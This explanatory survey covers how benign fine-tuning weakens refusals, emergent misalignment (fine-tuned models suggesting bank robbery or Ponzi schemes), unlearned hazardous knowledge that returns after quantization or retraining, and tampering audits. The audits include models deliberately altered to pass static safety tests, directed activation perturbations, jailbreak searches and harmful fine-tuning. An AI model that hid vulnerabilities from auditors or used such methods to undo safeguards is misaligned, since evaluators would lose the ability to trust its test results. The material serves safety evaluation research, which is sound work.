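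Chat models learn to open ordinary answers with phrases like "Sure, I'd be happy to help!", but many harmless fine-tuning datasets go straight to the answer. The model's predictions are therefore most wrong at the first few tokens, and the training updates are largest there. Qi and colleagues hypothesize that these updates also change the openings of refusals, which would explain how harmless data can do damage. The size of that change would depend on the tangent kernel. The timing fits their hypothesis. After 10 training steps on Samsum, a dataset of summarized conversations, the chat model's harmfulness rate had risen from 1.5% to 22.1%, and after more than 600 steps it was only 25.5%.

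They then tried two ways to prevent the damage. One penalized changes to the first five tokens during fine-tuning. The other added safety training beforehand, on examples where a reply starts harmfully and then turns into a refusal. The table shows the resulting harmfulness rates, which started at 1.5%. A gradual start means the step size increases slowly over the first ten steps.

| Training of Llama-2-7B-Chat | Conversation summaries | Database queries | 100 harmful examples |
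|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 23.4% | 15.4% | 88.9% |
| Ordinary, with gradual start | 3.8% | 3.3% | 89.4% |
| First tokens constrained | 23.1% | 2.0% | 29.1% |
| First tokens constrained, with gradual start | 3.2% | 3.2% | 4.6% |
| Extra safety training, then ordinary fine-tuning | 2.1% | 3.8% | 55.2% |

The results for harmful examples support the theory, since protecting the first tokens helped a great deal and a gradual start on its own did nothing. For the conversation summaries, however, a gradual start removed most of the damage, and protecting the first tokens without it did not help. So benign fine-tuning may do much of its harm through a few oversized early steps, which the person doing the training can avoid, often without hurting task performance. On the summaries, the gradual start left the model's task score unchanged.

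Later work qualifies this account. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) reports that a model's internal activity distinguishes harmful answers from harmless ones more clearly as the answer gets longer, if the activity is read at a marker that normally opens the assistant's turn. Recognition of harm therefore extends deep into an answer, even if refusal is shallow. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) found that introducing safety examples in stages suppressed unsafe tokens 2.7 times as strongly as standard training between positions 20 and 100 of a reply. Shallow refusal is therefore a result of common training methods, and developers can change it.

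Other researchers propose different causes. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) argues that benign fine-tuning disrupts a mechanism near the model's output that turns recognition of harm into refusal, which would also explain why refusals are easy to restore. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) lists more possible causes, including similarity between the safety examples and the later training data, and drift out of a "safe basin", a region of weight settings where a model stays safe. These explanations may well overlap.

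### Emergent misalignment

Fine-tuning can also change behavior other than refusals. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests answered with insecure code. The model then gave malicious answers to unrelated questions, an effect Betley and colleagues called emergent misalignment.

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, reproduced the effect at OpenAI and extended it to models trained on bad advice about health, law, car maintenance and other subjects. When a user asked for quick ways to make money, a model trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting. The test had 44 questions and counted an answer as misaligned only if it showed malicious intent or promoted something illegal or unethical.

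In the main control, models trained on correct answers to the same kinds of questions did not become misaligned. To test whether the misalignment was just a loss of refusals, the researchers repeated the experiment on a version of GPT-4o that had never learned to refuse. Its misalignment score was 7% before fine-tuning, because of a few narrow problems, and afterward it was about as broadly misaligned as the ordinary version. Losing refusals therefore can't be the whole explanation. Wang and colleagues found an internal feature associated with toxic characters that became more active in every misaligned model. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it suppressed the misalignment in fine-tuned models.

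It is less clear how often this happens by accident. A company could easily train a model on flawed code without noticing, but most of the experiments used answers that a language model had written to be wrong. With data written by people, Wang and colleagues saw broad misalignment only when the fine-tuned model had become slightly incoherent or the original was already slightly misaligned. *Activation Oracles* (2025) describes six models trained on bad financial, medical or sports advice mixed with ordinary chat data. Only one became significantly misaligned, giving misaligned answers 18% of the time (±8 points). The paper attributes the limited misalignment to the chat data. The effect is also easy to reverse, since 200 harmless examples removed it from the model trained on insecure code.

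The hospital should retest the model on questions unrelated to medical notes or refusal, but a small set could still miss the problem because the misalignment varies from question to question. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found that the original model's internal activity on a test question partly predicted how badly the fine-tuned model would answer it, which might help testers choose questions.

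### Models that start with similar scores

These results confirm that a model's safety score doesn't carry over to its derivatives, but they don't show that two models with equal scores would degrade differently. Perhaps every model that refuses 98% of harmful requests becomes less safe by about the same amount when fine-tuned on Alpaca. In that case, it would be enough to run a behavioral test and subtract a fixed amount from the score. Ruling this out requires giving the same fine-tuning to models that start with equal scores.

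Qi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat and Google's Gemma-1.1-7B-IT on the conversation summaries. Llama's harmfulness rate rose from 1.5% to 23.4%, while Gemma's rose from 1.8% to 2.0%. Most of this gap could come from the training settings, because the researchers used steps four times larger for Llama, and a gradual start alone brought Llama's rate down to 3.8%.

The copy of Llama with extra safety training is a better match. It ended at 2.1% after fine-tuning on the summaries, compared with 23.4% for the ordinary Llama under the same settings. The ordinary model had started at 1.5%, so the copy can't have started more than 1.5 points lower, and a standard test would have barely separated them, if at all. A different behavioral test separates them easily. When the reply began with five harmful tokens, the ordinary model complied 42.1% of the time and the copy 2.8%. This supports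 the case for better prompts, since a cleverer test of the unmodified models would have revealed the risk here.

The most direct evidence comes from Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026), in *Similar Models Learn Differently*. They made six versions of a partly trained OLMo model with 1 billion parameters, which differed only in the last 500 million tokens of pretraining (the long first stage of training, on general text). For those tokens, one version trained on ordinary web pages, another on safety text (harmful scenarios, unsafe drafts and critiques of them), and the other four on other material, such as mathematics. All six then received identical instruction training, which included examples of refusal.

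At this point the web and safety versions scored within about a point of each other on refusal, following instructions and general capability, and the safety version was not ahead on any of them. Lu and colleagues then trained both on the same 60,000 pairs of better and worse answers, a routine step in making a chat model. Averaged over three sets of harmful requests, refusal fell by 32.2 points in the web version and 24.0 in the safety version. This 8.2-point gap varied by only about 0.9 points between seeds. The gap appeared again when they used reinforcement learning to teach both models to find greatest common divisors, and also in a Pythia model. The other four versions got little or no protection.

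So models with equal scores could degrade by different amounts. Jiang and colleagues built their models to deceive a test, but nobody had done that with these. Safety text also protected the model only if it came last in the data.

The result has limits. The two versions had similar scores but not identical functions, so an untried test might have told them apart, as the five-token test did for Llama. The loss they shared was about three times as large as the difference between them, so deducting a standard amount from both scores would have been roughly right. The protection also shrank to almost nothing when the last stage was only a few hundredths of a percent of the training before it. For a model trained on trillions of tokens, 500 million tokens of safety text at the end would probably make little difference.

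## Unlearned knowledge that returns after compression or retraining

Unlearning means trying to train specific knowledge out of a finished model, so that removing the model's refusals would not expose that knowledge. Developers want to remove dangerous material, copyrighted text, and personal data that European law may require them to delete. Ideally, the resulting model behaves like one that never saw the material. Retraining from scratch without the material would be more reliable, but it costs too much to repeat for every removal request.

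Unlearned models often do well on behavioral tests, but in several experiments the knowledge came back when researchers rounded the weights or trained the model a little more.

### How unlearning works

Unlearning usually starts from two datasets, a forget set and a retain set. Ordinary training lowers a model's loss on a text, while gradient ascent, the simplest unlearning method, raises the loss on the forget set, so each step makes the model worse at predicting that text. Used alone, gradient ascent ruins the model. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization*, applied it to a language model trained on news articles. The model then scored 0 on questions about both the articles it was supposed to forget and the ones it was supposed to keep.

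Most methods therefore minimize a sum of two terms:

L_forget(w) + α · L_retain(w).

The first term falls as the model gets worse at the forget set, the second rises as it gets worse at the retain set, and α sets the balance between them. For the second term, developers use either the ordinary training loss on the retain set or a penalty for any departure from the original model's predictions on it. For the first term, a common alternative to gradient ascent is negative preference optimization, which lowers a text's probability less strongly once the model assigns it a much lower probability than the original model did.

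The weights hardly move because of the second term. A training step on the forget set also shifts the model's outputs on other text, by an amount that depends on the tangent kernel, so large steps would damage knowledge the developer wants to keep. Zhang and colleagues note that MUSE, a standard unlearning benchmark, uses a peak learning rate 30 times lower than the one Meta used to train Llama 3 8B. In principle the weights could still move far, since the retain term restricts only outputs and very different weights can give the same outputs. But unlearning starts from the original weights and takes small steps, so it usually ends close to them.

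Mishra and Mehreen (2026), in *QUAIL*, measured how much unlearning changed the weights of one model with 7 billion parameters. About 83% of the weights did not change. The average change was 0.00003 and the largest was 0.0165.

### Why rounding can undo unlearning

A simple quantizer with N bits finds the largest weight in a block, ignoring signs, and divides it by 2^(N−1) to get the step size Δ. It then replaces each weight w with the nearest multiple of Δ:

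Q(w) = Δ · round(w/Δ).

Quantization with step size Δ rounds every weight w between (i − ½)Δ and (i + ½)Δ to Q(w) = iΔ. If unlearning changes a weight from w to w + δ and both values lie in the same interval, then Q(w + δ) = Q(w), so quantization erases the change. If the weights are spread evenly over their intervals, a change smaller than Δ crosses a boundary with probability |δ|/Δ.

For example, if the largest weight in a block is 0.8, 4-bit quantization rounds the block's weights to multiples of 0.8/8 = 0.1. A weight that unlearning moves from 0.23100 to 0.23103 rounds to 0.2 both before and after. A weight that moves from 0.24998 to 0.25001 rounds to 0.3 instead of 0.2, but a shift this small changes the rounded value of only about 3 weights in 10,000. Mishra and Mehreen found that more than 99.9% of the weights in their unlearned model rounded to the same 4-bit value as in the original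 model.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that the compressed unlearned model is almost the same as the compressed original, which still contains the targeted knowledge. This is probably largely true, but the argument has a gap. The few weights that cross a rounding boundary move by a whole step, 0.1 instead of 0.00003, so the average change over many weights stays about the same. With 8 bits, the step in the example is 0.00625, still about 200 times the size of the change, so rounding would erase about 99.5% of the changes there too. Yet 8-bit quantization hardly affected forgetting in their experiments.

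Wang, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Quantization-Robust Unlearning through the Lens of Retain-Forget Loss Landscapes Interaction*, give a second explanation. They write the effect of the rounding error ε on a loss L as

L(w + ε) ≈ L(w) + g·ε + ½ εᵀHε,

where g is the slope of the loss and H its curvature. In their plots, the loss on the forget set curves sharply around the unlearned weights, while the loss on the retain set is much flatter. A small displacement in any direction can therefore spoil the forgetting and leave other abilities mostly intact. This would help explain the difference between 4 and 8 bits, because a rounding error 16 times larger makes the curvature term 256 times larger.

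### Knowledge retained at full precision and at 4 bits

Zhang and colleagues tested the effect on MUSE, which has one forget set of BBC news articles and another of Harry Potter novels. They gave each model the opening of a passage and scored the overlap between its continuation and the real text from 0 to 100. They also tested a control model that had been trained on the retain set but never on the forget set. The table shows the scores for the four methods that include a retain term.

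| Model | News, full precision | News, 4-bit | Novels, full precision | Novels, 4-bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 58.4 | 34.2 | 99.8 | 85.3 |
| Never saw the forget set | 20.8 | 18.5 | 14.3 | 13.6 |
| Gradient ascent, with training on retained text | 0.0 | 25.0 | 0.0 | 17.9 |
| Gradient ascent, with prediction penalty | 14.1 | 33.8 | 13.0 | 75.6 |
| Negative preference, with training on retained text | 0.3 | 33.2 | 0.4 | 66.0 |
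| Negative preference, with prediction penalty | 16.6 | 34.1 | 12.4 | 70.9 |

At full precision, the model unlearned by gradient ascent with a prediction penalty scored 13.0 for copying the novels, and the model that had never seen them scored 14.3. After the same 4-bit rounding, the unlearned model scored 75.6 and the other scored 13.6. The two diverged far more than Lu and colleagues' two OLMo models did, and this was not predictable from their original copying scores. But a broader test would have distinguished them, because the unlearned model was much worse at questions about the retained material (33.7 against 74.5).

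Rounding also restored some of that lost ability. On the news data, the same unlearning method had cut the score on retained questions to 23.1. Rounding raised it to 45.8, close to the 48.2 that the original model scored after rounding. Rounding normally makes a model slightly worse, so this rise suggests that it reversed the unlearning, including its side effects. Two more elaborate 4-bit quantizers, GPTQ and AWQ, gave nearly the same results on the news data.

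Zhang and colleagues report that models unlearned using methods with a retain term kept an average of 21% of the knowledge at full precision and 83% at 4 bits. Wang and colleagues give lower figures for the news data, about 13% and 54%. Their figures come from the same experiment, since their baseline scores match Zhang and colleagues' scores to the decimal. Averaging the news scores in the table over the four methods and dividing by the original model's full-precision score of 58.4 gives the 13% and 54%. Zhang and colleagues' 83% covers more than this one score, and they seem to have compared the 4-bit models with the 4-bit original, which retains less than the full-precision original. On the news data, that comparison would give 92% instead of 54%.

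The 54% is the relevant figure for a publisher concerned about how much of its text a compressed model can still reproduce, while the 92% is more useful for judging how much of the unlearning survived. It suggests that very little did. Both figures somewhat overstate what the models remember, because even a model that has never seen an article gets some of the words right.

### Cases where the knowledge did not return

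Gradient ascent without a retain term kept the forgotten knowledge from returning at 4 bits, but only because it had destroyed the model. Abitante, Pasquali and colleagues (2026) reran the standard methods on the same benchmark in *Quantization-Robust LLM Unlearning via Low-Rank Adaptation*, and their results are a more interesting exception. They describe the methods as failing under 4-bit quantization, but no score for copying the forgotten text or answering questions about it rose by more than 1.4 points.

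Many of those models had barely forgotten anything, so they had little to recover. But one model, trained by gradient ascent with continued training on retained text, scored 0 for copying the novels both before and after rounding, and at full precision it had kept nearly all of the knowledge it was meant to retain. The same method had also shown the weakest recovery on the novels in Zhang and colleagues' experiment. So whether rounding restores unlearned knowledge depends on the method and its settings, and a developer can't assume either outcome.

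Several groups have designed methods to survive rounding, mostly by making larger changes to fewer weights. Zhang and colleagues raised the learning rate and updated only the parts of the network with the largest gradients on the forget set. For gradient ascent with a prediction penalty, this lowered the score for copying the novels at 4 bits from 75.6 to 16.4, but it also lowered the score on retained questions from 51.3 to 35.5. In another combination, the model's score on a trivia test fell to 0. Zhang and colleagues say the method is highly sensitive to its settings.

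Wang and colleagues simulate the rounding during unlearning for the weights where forgetting is most fragile, and they update only selected layers. On the news data, this lowered one copying score for the 4-bit model from 33.2 to 21.8, close to the score of a model that never saw the articles. The score on retained questions also fell, from 48.2 to 37.2.

Abitante and colleagues froze the original weights and trained a LoRA add-on at a higher learning rate, then merged it into the weights before rounding. One resulting model reproduced almost none of the novels at 4 bits and answered retained questions about as well as the original model did after rounding. With a different forgetting term, the add-on improved forgetting but cut the full-precision score on retained questions from 60.3 to 41.8. On the news data, the approach mostly failed to make the models forget in the first place.

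Mishra and Mehreen require the unlearned model's outputs on the forget set to differ from the original's by at least half a rounding step. They argue that this guarantees weight changes large enough to cross a rounding boundary, and they report that forgetting survives 4-bit rounding. The guarantee looks doubtful. In Network B, from the two-weight example, changing the small weight by 0.01 moves the output by 0.1, so outputs can change a lot without any weight changing much.

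*KUDA* (Fang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports the results most relevant to dangerous knowledge. Its method changes the model's internal activity on the forget set, using only a few layers that seem to store facts, and filters out changes that would disturb retained knowledge. *KUDA* tests the method on WMDP, a multiple-choice test of hazardous biology and cybersecurity knowledge on which guessing scores about 25%. The last three columns show results on MMLU, a broad test of general knowledge.

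| Model | WMDP, original | WMDP, unlearned | WMDP, unlearned and 4-bit | MMLU, original | MMLU, unlearned | MMLU, unlearned and 4-bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | 51.6 | 28.0 | 27.5 | 58.1 | 57.1 | 54.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 48.8 | 26.3 | 25.2 | 63.3 | 60.6 | 52.9 |
| Qwen3-8B | 56.5 | 27.1 | 25.6 | 73.0 | 68.9 | 65.1 |

The hazardous knowledge did not return at 4 bits, and unlearning lowered general knowledge scores by between 1 and 4 points. The further drop after rounding is harder to interpret without scores for the original models after rounding, since rounding usually lowers scores anyway. In *LUNAR*, Shen, Qiu and colleagues (2025) also report that quantization does not affect their method, which redirects a model's internal activity so that the model responds that it cannot answer.

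Developers can check the effects of quantization in advance, because it needs no new training data and a few methods and precisions account for much of its use. They can compress the unlearned model in each of the common ways and repeat the test, which would have exposed every failure in Zhang and colleagues' table before release. These checks would not cover further training, which has no such short list of variants. Fang and colleagues' three robustness tests, for example, covered prompts, quantization and traces of the training data, but not retraining.

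### Relearning and its controls

Relearning is further training that brings unlearned knowledge back, whether or not the new data includes the forgotten material. Fang and colleagues cite work by Hu and colleagues in which fine-tuning on retained data alone restored the removed information. This is strong evidence that the knowledge was still in the weights, provided that it couldn't be inferred from the retained data. The hospital might therefore bring back unlearned material by accident when it trains the model on its own notes.

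When the further training does include the forgotten material, a higher score alone proves little, because any model learns something from text containing the answers. *Open-MMUnlearning* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual control, in which a second model that never saw the material gets the same data and the same amount of training. If the unlearned model improves substantially more, it probably retained some of the knowledge. Suppose both models answer 10% of the questions correctly before this training, and afterward the unlearned model reaches 60% while the other reaches 25%. Fresh learning can account for about 15 points of the unlearned model's rise, and the other 35 points suggest retained knowledge.

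The comparison works best if the two models start with similar scores, and often they don't. On the news data, two of Zhang and colleagues' unlearned models scored almost 0 for copying the articles, while the model that had never seen them scored 20.8. A model can only score that far below one that never saw the articles by avoiding the right words. Part of any later rise might come from the model no longer avoiding those words, so researchers should report the final scores as well as the increases.

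### Measuring the depth of unlearning

A measurement of the unlearned model that predicted whether the knowledge could return would be useful. Lee, Kim and Jo (2026), in *Measuring the Depth of LLM Unlearning via Activation Patching*, compared 20 candidate measurements on 150 unlearned models, made from a 1-billion-parameter Llama model with eight methods and various settings. The forget set was 400 questions and answers about invented authors, so no model could have known the answers from its earlier training.

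Some of the measures use only the model's outputs, such as the word overlap between its answers and the correct ones, while others use its internal activity or gradients. Lee and colleagues' own measure, the Unlearning Depth Score, compares the unlearned model with a control that never saw the forget set, using the original model to test both. They run the control on a question, copy its internal activity at one layer into the original, and record the drop, D₁, in the original's log-probability for the right answer. They repeat this with the unlearned model in place of the control to get D₂. If the unlearned model has lost the fact at that layer, D₂ should be about as large as D₁. If the fact is still there, the original can still recover it from the copied activity, and D₂ will be close to 0. The score is the average of D₂/D₁, limited to the range from 0 to 1, over the layers where D₁ is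 not negligible, with more weight on layers where D₁ is larger.

A score of 1 means the fact is as absent as in the control. One model that had learned to answer "I don't know" scored only 0.076 overall, with 0.624 on yes-or-no questions and 0.038 on book titles, so its training had mostly changed its answers about the books and left the knowledge in place.

Lee and colleagues judged each measure in three ways. The first was how well it separated 30 models trained on the material from 30 that were not, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The second was how little it changed when they quantized the unlearned models to 4 bits. The third was whether, after one pass of training on the forget set, it changed by the same amount for the unlearned model as for the control. Writing Δ_u and Δ_c for those two changes, the relearning score is

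1 − |Δ_u − Δ_c| / (|Δ_u| + |Δ_c|).

The table gives a selection of the results.

| Measure | What it uses | Separation | Stability under quantization | Stability under relearning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unlearning Depth Score | Internal activity | 0.971 | 0.968 | 0.900 |
| Logit lens (answers decoded from middle layers) | Internal activity | 0.927 | 0.959 | 0.812 |
| Truth ratio (probability of right against wrong answers) | Outputs | 0.947 | 0.996 | 0.234 |
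| Extraction strength (how much of an answer the model can complete) | Outputs | 0.891 | 0.970 | 0.770 |
| Word overlap | Outputs | 0.722 | 0.934 | 0.203 |
| Fisher information (sensitivity of individual weights) | Gradients | 0.712 | 0.583 | 0.946 |
| CKA (similarity of internal activity) | Internal activity | 0.648 | 0.997 | 0.013 |

Word overlap performed poorly as a measure under relearning. If the unlearned model and the control both improve, a score of 0.2 means the unlearned model improved about nine times as much. Models that seemed to have lost their knowledge of the authors recovered the answers much faster than a model new to them could learn them. Measures of a model's internals are not necessarily better, since they include both the best and the worst of the 20 measures overall.

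Quantization had less effect on this collection of models than Zhang and colleagues' findings would suggest. The eight measures based on the models' answers all scored at least 0.85 for stability. By the same formula, the jump from 13.0 to 75.6 on the Harry Potter novels would score 0.29. So 4-bit rounding apparently brought back little unlearned knowledge. Larger training steps may be one reason, since many of the models were trained with learning rates two to five times the one in MUSE.

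Lee and colleagues suggest that the stability of their score makes it a strong predictor of lasting erasure, so that developers could skip the tests on modified copies. This goes further than their evidence, because a measure can be stable without predicting anything. CKA, for example, barely changed under quantization but was poor at distinguishing which models had seen the material. A test of prediction would score each unlearned model first, then modify it and check whether the models with low scores recovered more of the unlearned knowledge. The depth score also requires a control model that never saw the material, which a developer of a large model rarely has. Without the control, the ranking of the 150 models hardly changed, but the scores lost their fixed scale, so a developer could tell which of two models had forgotten more but not whether either had forgotten enough.

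Chen and colleagues ran a similar comparison of 13 measures on models that handle images as well as text, and the measures based on word overlap ranked highest. One of them scored 0.964 for stability under relearning, compared with 0.203 for word overlap in Lee and colleagues' study. The difference may be because Chen and colleagues' models had little to recover. In their main comparison of unlearning methods, the original model scored 0.687 for forgetting before any unlearning, and the model that had never seen the material scored 0.696. A measure that works in one setting may therefore fail in another, and developers would need to validate it on models like their own, using controls that actually contain different knowledge.

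## Auditing a model by changing it

A tester who cannot read a model's weights can still learn about them by changing a copy. Networks A and B, the two-weight networks from earlier, both compute f(x) = x. Suppose the tester trains a copy of each for one step toward 0, at a learning rate η of 0.01, and then checks the output for x = 1. Multiplying the two updated weights gives

new output = 1 − η(w₁² + w₂²) + η².

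The copy of Network A outputs 0.9801 and the copy of Network B outputs 0, so w₁² + w₂² must be 2 in the first network and 100.01 in the second. The tester already knew that w₁·w₂ = 1. Together, these two facts determine the weights, apart from their order and sign.

This is a small-scale tampering evaluation, in which the tester modifies copies of a model and tests how they behave. The method is still behavioral because the tester looks only at outputs, but it estimates H(m(w)) for each modification m that the tester tries, rather than only H(w). A claim about modified copies requires only evidence about how those copies behave, so the tester doesn't need to recover the model's weights, which are far too numerous in a language model to recover this way.

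Tampering also includes changing a model's internal activity while it runs. This is closely related to changing the weights, since adding the same numbers to one layer's activity every time has the same effect as giving that layer a few extra weights.

### Three models that pass static tests

Jiang and colleagues use the term "audit gap" for the difference between the safety that static tests can certify and the vulnerability that only an intervention reveals. A static test observes a model without changing it. They trained altered counterparts of Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen 2.5 3B to match the originals under testing.

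Their first static test, which was behavioral, included 60 direct harmful requests, with results in the table below, and 25 harmless questions, of which every model answered at least 24. Results on 15 jailbreak prompts were mixed. The altered Llama complied with five and its original with none, while the altered Gemma did slightly better than its original and the altered Qwen slightly worse. The Llama difference could be chance (p = 0.06), but a careful tester might have investigated it.

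The second static test used a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activity. The researchers trained it on each original model to distinguish refusals from harmful answers, then applied it unchanged to the altered model. It separated the two kinds of reply almost perfectly in every model.

So looking inside a model doesn't necessarily reveal more than looking at its outputs. The probe read the activity during the reply, but the altered models looked very different from their originals just before it, at the end of the prompt. On a scale where the original is 0 and an openly harmful version is 1, their activity at the middle layer scored 0.98 or 0.99. A static test there would have exposed them, but the tester would have needed a harmful version of the model to know what to look for, and the researchers had made theirs by fine-tuning.

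They then intervened on the models in two main ways. One was to change the internal activity at a middle layer by at most 6% of its usual size. For each of 100 harmful requests, a program searched within this limit for a change that would make the model begin its reply by agreeing. As a control, they applied random changes of the same size. If the random changes had worked just as well, the altered models would simply have been fragile.

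The other intervention was harmful fine-tuning. Enough of it will make any small open-weight model comply with harmful requests, so the researchers checked every five steps to see how soon compliance reached 80%. They used two datasets, one from a source they had also used to make the altered models and one that was new to those models. The table gives the results, with the fine-tuning figures averaged over three runs.

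| Test | Gemma, original | Gemma, altered | Llama, original | Llama, altered | Qwen, original | Qwen, altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compliance with direct requests | 0% | 0% | 2% | 0% | 13% | 5% |
| Compliance under directed perturbation | 3% | 54% | 9% | 86% | 48% | 82% |
| Compliance under random perturbation | 1% | 0% | 5% | 1% | 12% | 7% |
| Steps to 80% compliance, familiar data | 10 | 5 | 16.7 | 5 | 25 | 5 |
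| Steps to 80% compliance, new data | 20 | 13.3 | 11.7 | 5 | 18.3 | 5 |

Both interventions separate every altered model from its original, although all of the models had looked about equally safe on direct requests. The contrast under perturbation is weakest for Qwen because the original Qwen was already easy to push into complying. On new data, the altered Gemma took about 13 steps to break instead of 5, so part of its vulnerability to the familiar data may have come from its training, but it still broke before its original did.

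The fine-tuning results are more relevant to a safety claim about derivatives. A fine-tuned copy is a single modified model that someone could share, and the number of steps specifies how much fine-tuning was allowed. The program computed a new perturbation for every request, so the 86% for Llama does not describe any one derivative. It does show how small a change was enough to turn most refusals into compliance.

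A stronger search for prompts also revealed the difference between the two Llama models, which complicates the case against behavioral testing. The researchers ran an automated search for jailbreak text, and it succeeded on 52% of 25 requests for the altered model and 16% for the original. The search uses the model's gradients, so the tester needs the weights, but it produces ordinary text that anyone could type. The researchers did not run it on Gemma or Qwen.

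### The Latent Vulnerability Score

Jiang and colleagues also propose a measure of how much safety a model loses for a given amount of perturbation. For a request x, the Latent Vulnerability Score is

LVS(x) = max(S(y) − S(y′), 0) / (log(1 + ‖δ‖) + 0.0001).

Here y is the model's normal reply, and y′ is its reply under a perturbation δ of size ‖δ‖. S is a harmlessness score from a separate model, with higher values for safer replies. The logarithm keeps a few very large perturbations from dominating the results, and the 0.0001 prevents division by zero. If the harmlessness score drops from 2 to 1, the LVS is about 0.72 for a perturbation of size 3 and about 0.29 for one of size 30. A model's overall score is the median LVS over all requests.

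At the middle layer, the altered models scored 2.5 to 3.1 times as high as their originals: 0.56 against 0.22 for Gemma, 0.71 against 0.23 for Llama, and 0.22 against 0.08 for Qwen. These scores come from only 24 requests, and the difference for Qwen could be due to chance, based on a request-by-request comparison.

An openly harmful model has an LVS close to 0 because it has no safety left to lose, so the score is meaningful only alongside an ordinary refusal test. The score also depends on how large a model's internal activity usually is, which varies between model families and layers. At the first layer, the altered Llama scored 25.4, which the researchers dismiss as an artifact of scale. A developer could therefore use the LVS to compare two versions of one model, but a regulator couldn't set one threshold for all models.

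### The same audit on released models

The altered models have only 2 to 3 billion parameters, and because they were built deliberately, they prove that an audit gap is possible but not that it is common. It is also unknown whether the hidden vulnerability would survive quantization.

To get some evidence about ordinary models, the researchers audited five released models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Four had safety training, and the fifth, Dolphin, was a version of Llama without it, included for comparison. The researchers applied directed perturbations to each model, as well as steering, which adds one fixed direction to the model's internal activity for every request. They ran random controls for both methods.

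In the four models with safety training, directed perturbations did not clearly outperform random ones. Steering made a difference only for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which complied with 16 of 60 harmful requests when steered and 8 when perturbed in a random direction. Without any intervention, this model already complied with 15% of direct requests, compared with at most 3% for the other three, so an ordinary refusal test would have ranked it last anyway. The survey is small, but it gives no sign that ordinary safety training produces the large gap found in the altered models.

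The survey did not include fine-tuning, however, which matters for at least one of the models. Llama-3-8B-Instruct-RR, which was trained to become incoherent on harmful requests, complied with none of the 60 requests under any perturbation or steering. *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (Che, Casper and colleagues, 2025) included the same model among nine versions of Llama tested for resistance to jailbreaks. It reports that tampering could break every safety-tuned model in the set, and that fine-tuning was especially effective. A model's resistance to one kind of modification is therefore weak evidence that it will resist another.

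### Predicting attacks that nobody has tried

Most of Che and colleagues' study concerned unlearning. They used eight methods to make Llama-3-8B-Instruct forget hazardous biology and saved eight snapshots during each method's training. They also included one model published by another group, for a total of 65. They attacked each model in 11 ways, five through prompts and six through tampering. The tampering attacks were two kinds of change to internal activity, pruning, and three kinds of fine-tuning, one of which used only general text from Wikipedia. Each attack had to work for any question, so none could force the right answer to a particular one.

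The next table shows scores on the biology part of WMDP for five of the methods, using the best snapshot from each. Guessing scores about 25%. The last column gives the quality of the model's written answers to ordinary questions, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Model | Before any attack | After best prompt attack | After best tampering attack | Written answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original Llama | 70% | 75% | 71% | 0.78 |
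| Representation rerouting | 26% | 28% | 66% | 0.76 |
| Erasure of language memory | 24% | 38% | 71% | 0.76 |
| Random misdirection | 26% | 34% | 57% | 0.68 |
| Gradient difference | 25% | 27% | 67% | 0.13 |
| Tamper attack resistance | 28% | 29% | 36% | 0.12 |

If we tested the model only with prompts, representation rerouting would seem to have removed the knowledge almost completely, but tampering brought most of it back. The only method that resisted tampering fairly well left a model that could barely write.

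New learning can't explain much of this recovery. In one of the attacks, a single training step on 64 passages of non-hazardous biology raised the hazardous score by more than 25 points for six of the eight methods.

Che and colleagues examined whether tampering could predict how well prompt attacks that a tester hasn't thought of would work. They had not used any of the five prompt attacks in training the models, so these could stand in for unforeseen ones. The better of the two strongest kinds of fine-tuning recovered at least as much knowledge as the best prompt attack in 64 of the 65 models. The UK AI Security Institute contributed another attack and kept it secret from the people who trained the models. Fine-tuning did at least as well as this attack in 60 of the 65.

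The milder forms of tampering, pruning and fine-tuning on general text, recovered less knowledge, but they tended to work best on the same models as prompt attacks did. This held for the Institute's attack too, though the relationship was weaker. When the researchers used four other attacks to predict each model's worst result under prompt attack, allowing tampering attacks among the four raised the correlation with the true result from 0.77 to 0.83. Tampering did not consistently help predict the average result.

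### Why tampering tests matter for closed models

These results give a provider some reason to test modified copies of a model even if it never releases or retrains the model, because it still has to worry about prompts that nobody has tried. Che and colleagues compare tampering to testing a building under loads well beyond those it will carry. If a model stays safe when testers fine-tune it toward harm, a clever prompt probably won't make it harmful either. The test also takes little compute. Most of their fine-tuning attacks took 16 training steps or fewer, while their gradient-guided prompt searches ran the model thousands of times per attack.

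The evidence for this is narrower than it appears from the figure of 64 out of 65. All the models derive from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, and 64 of them are snapshots from only eight training methods, so they are far from independent. The jailbreak experiments, which used nine models, showed no clear correlation between tampering and the five prompt attacks. Fine-tuning also did not generally outperform Cascade, a commercial multi-turn attack. Success at tampering on WMDP predicted little about results on a different test of dangerous biology.

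A bad result is also harder to interpret for a closed model than for an open one. Representation rerouting scored 66% after tampering but only 28% after the best prompt attack. The 66% figure is the relevant one for an open-weight release, since users can tamper with the model themselves, but it is only a pessimistic estimate for a closed model, whose true risk may be much closer to 28%. A closed-model provider will rarely get the reassuring result, because fine-tuning breaks nearly every current model. The milder tampering tests may be more useful to that provider, since they can help rank models by how well they are likely to resist prompt attacks.

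There is also a theoretical reason for caution about changes to internal activity. In *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective*, Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026) prove that steering almost surely puts a model into an internal state that no prompt can produce. Prompts consist of whole tokens, so the states they produce are separate points in a continuous space, and a point shifted in some direction will almost never land exactly on another. They conclude that successfully steering a model does not by itself show that a prompt could achieve the same result.

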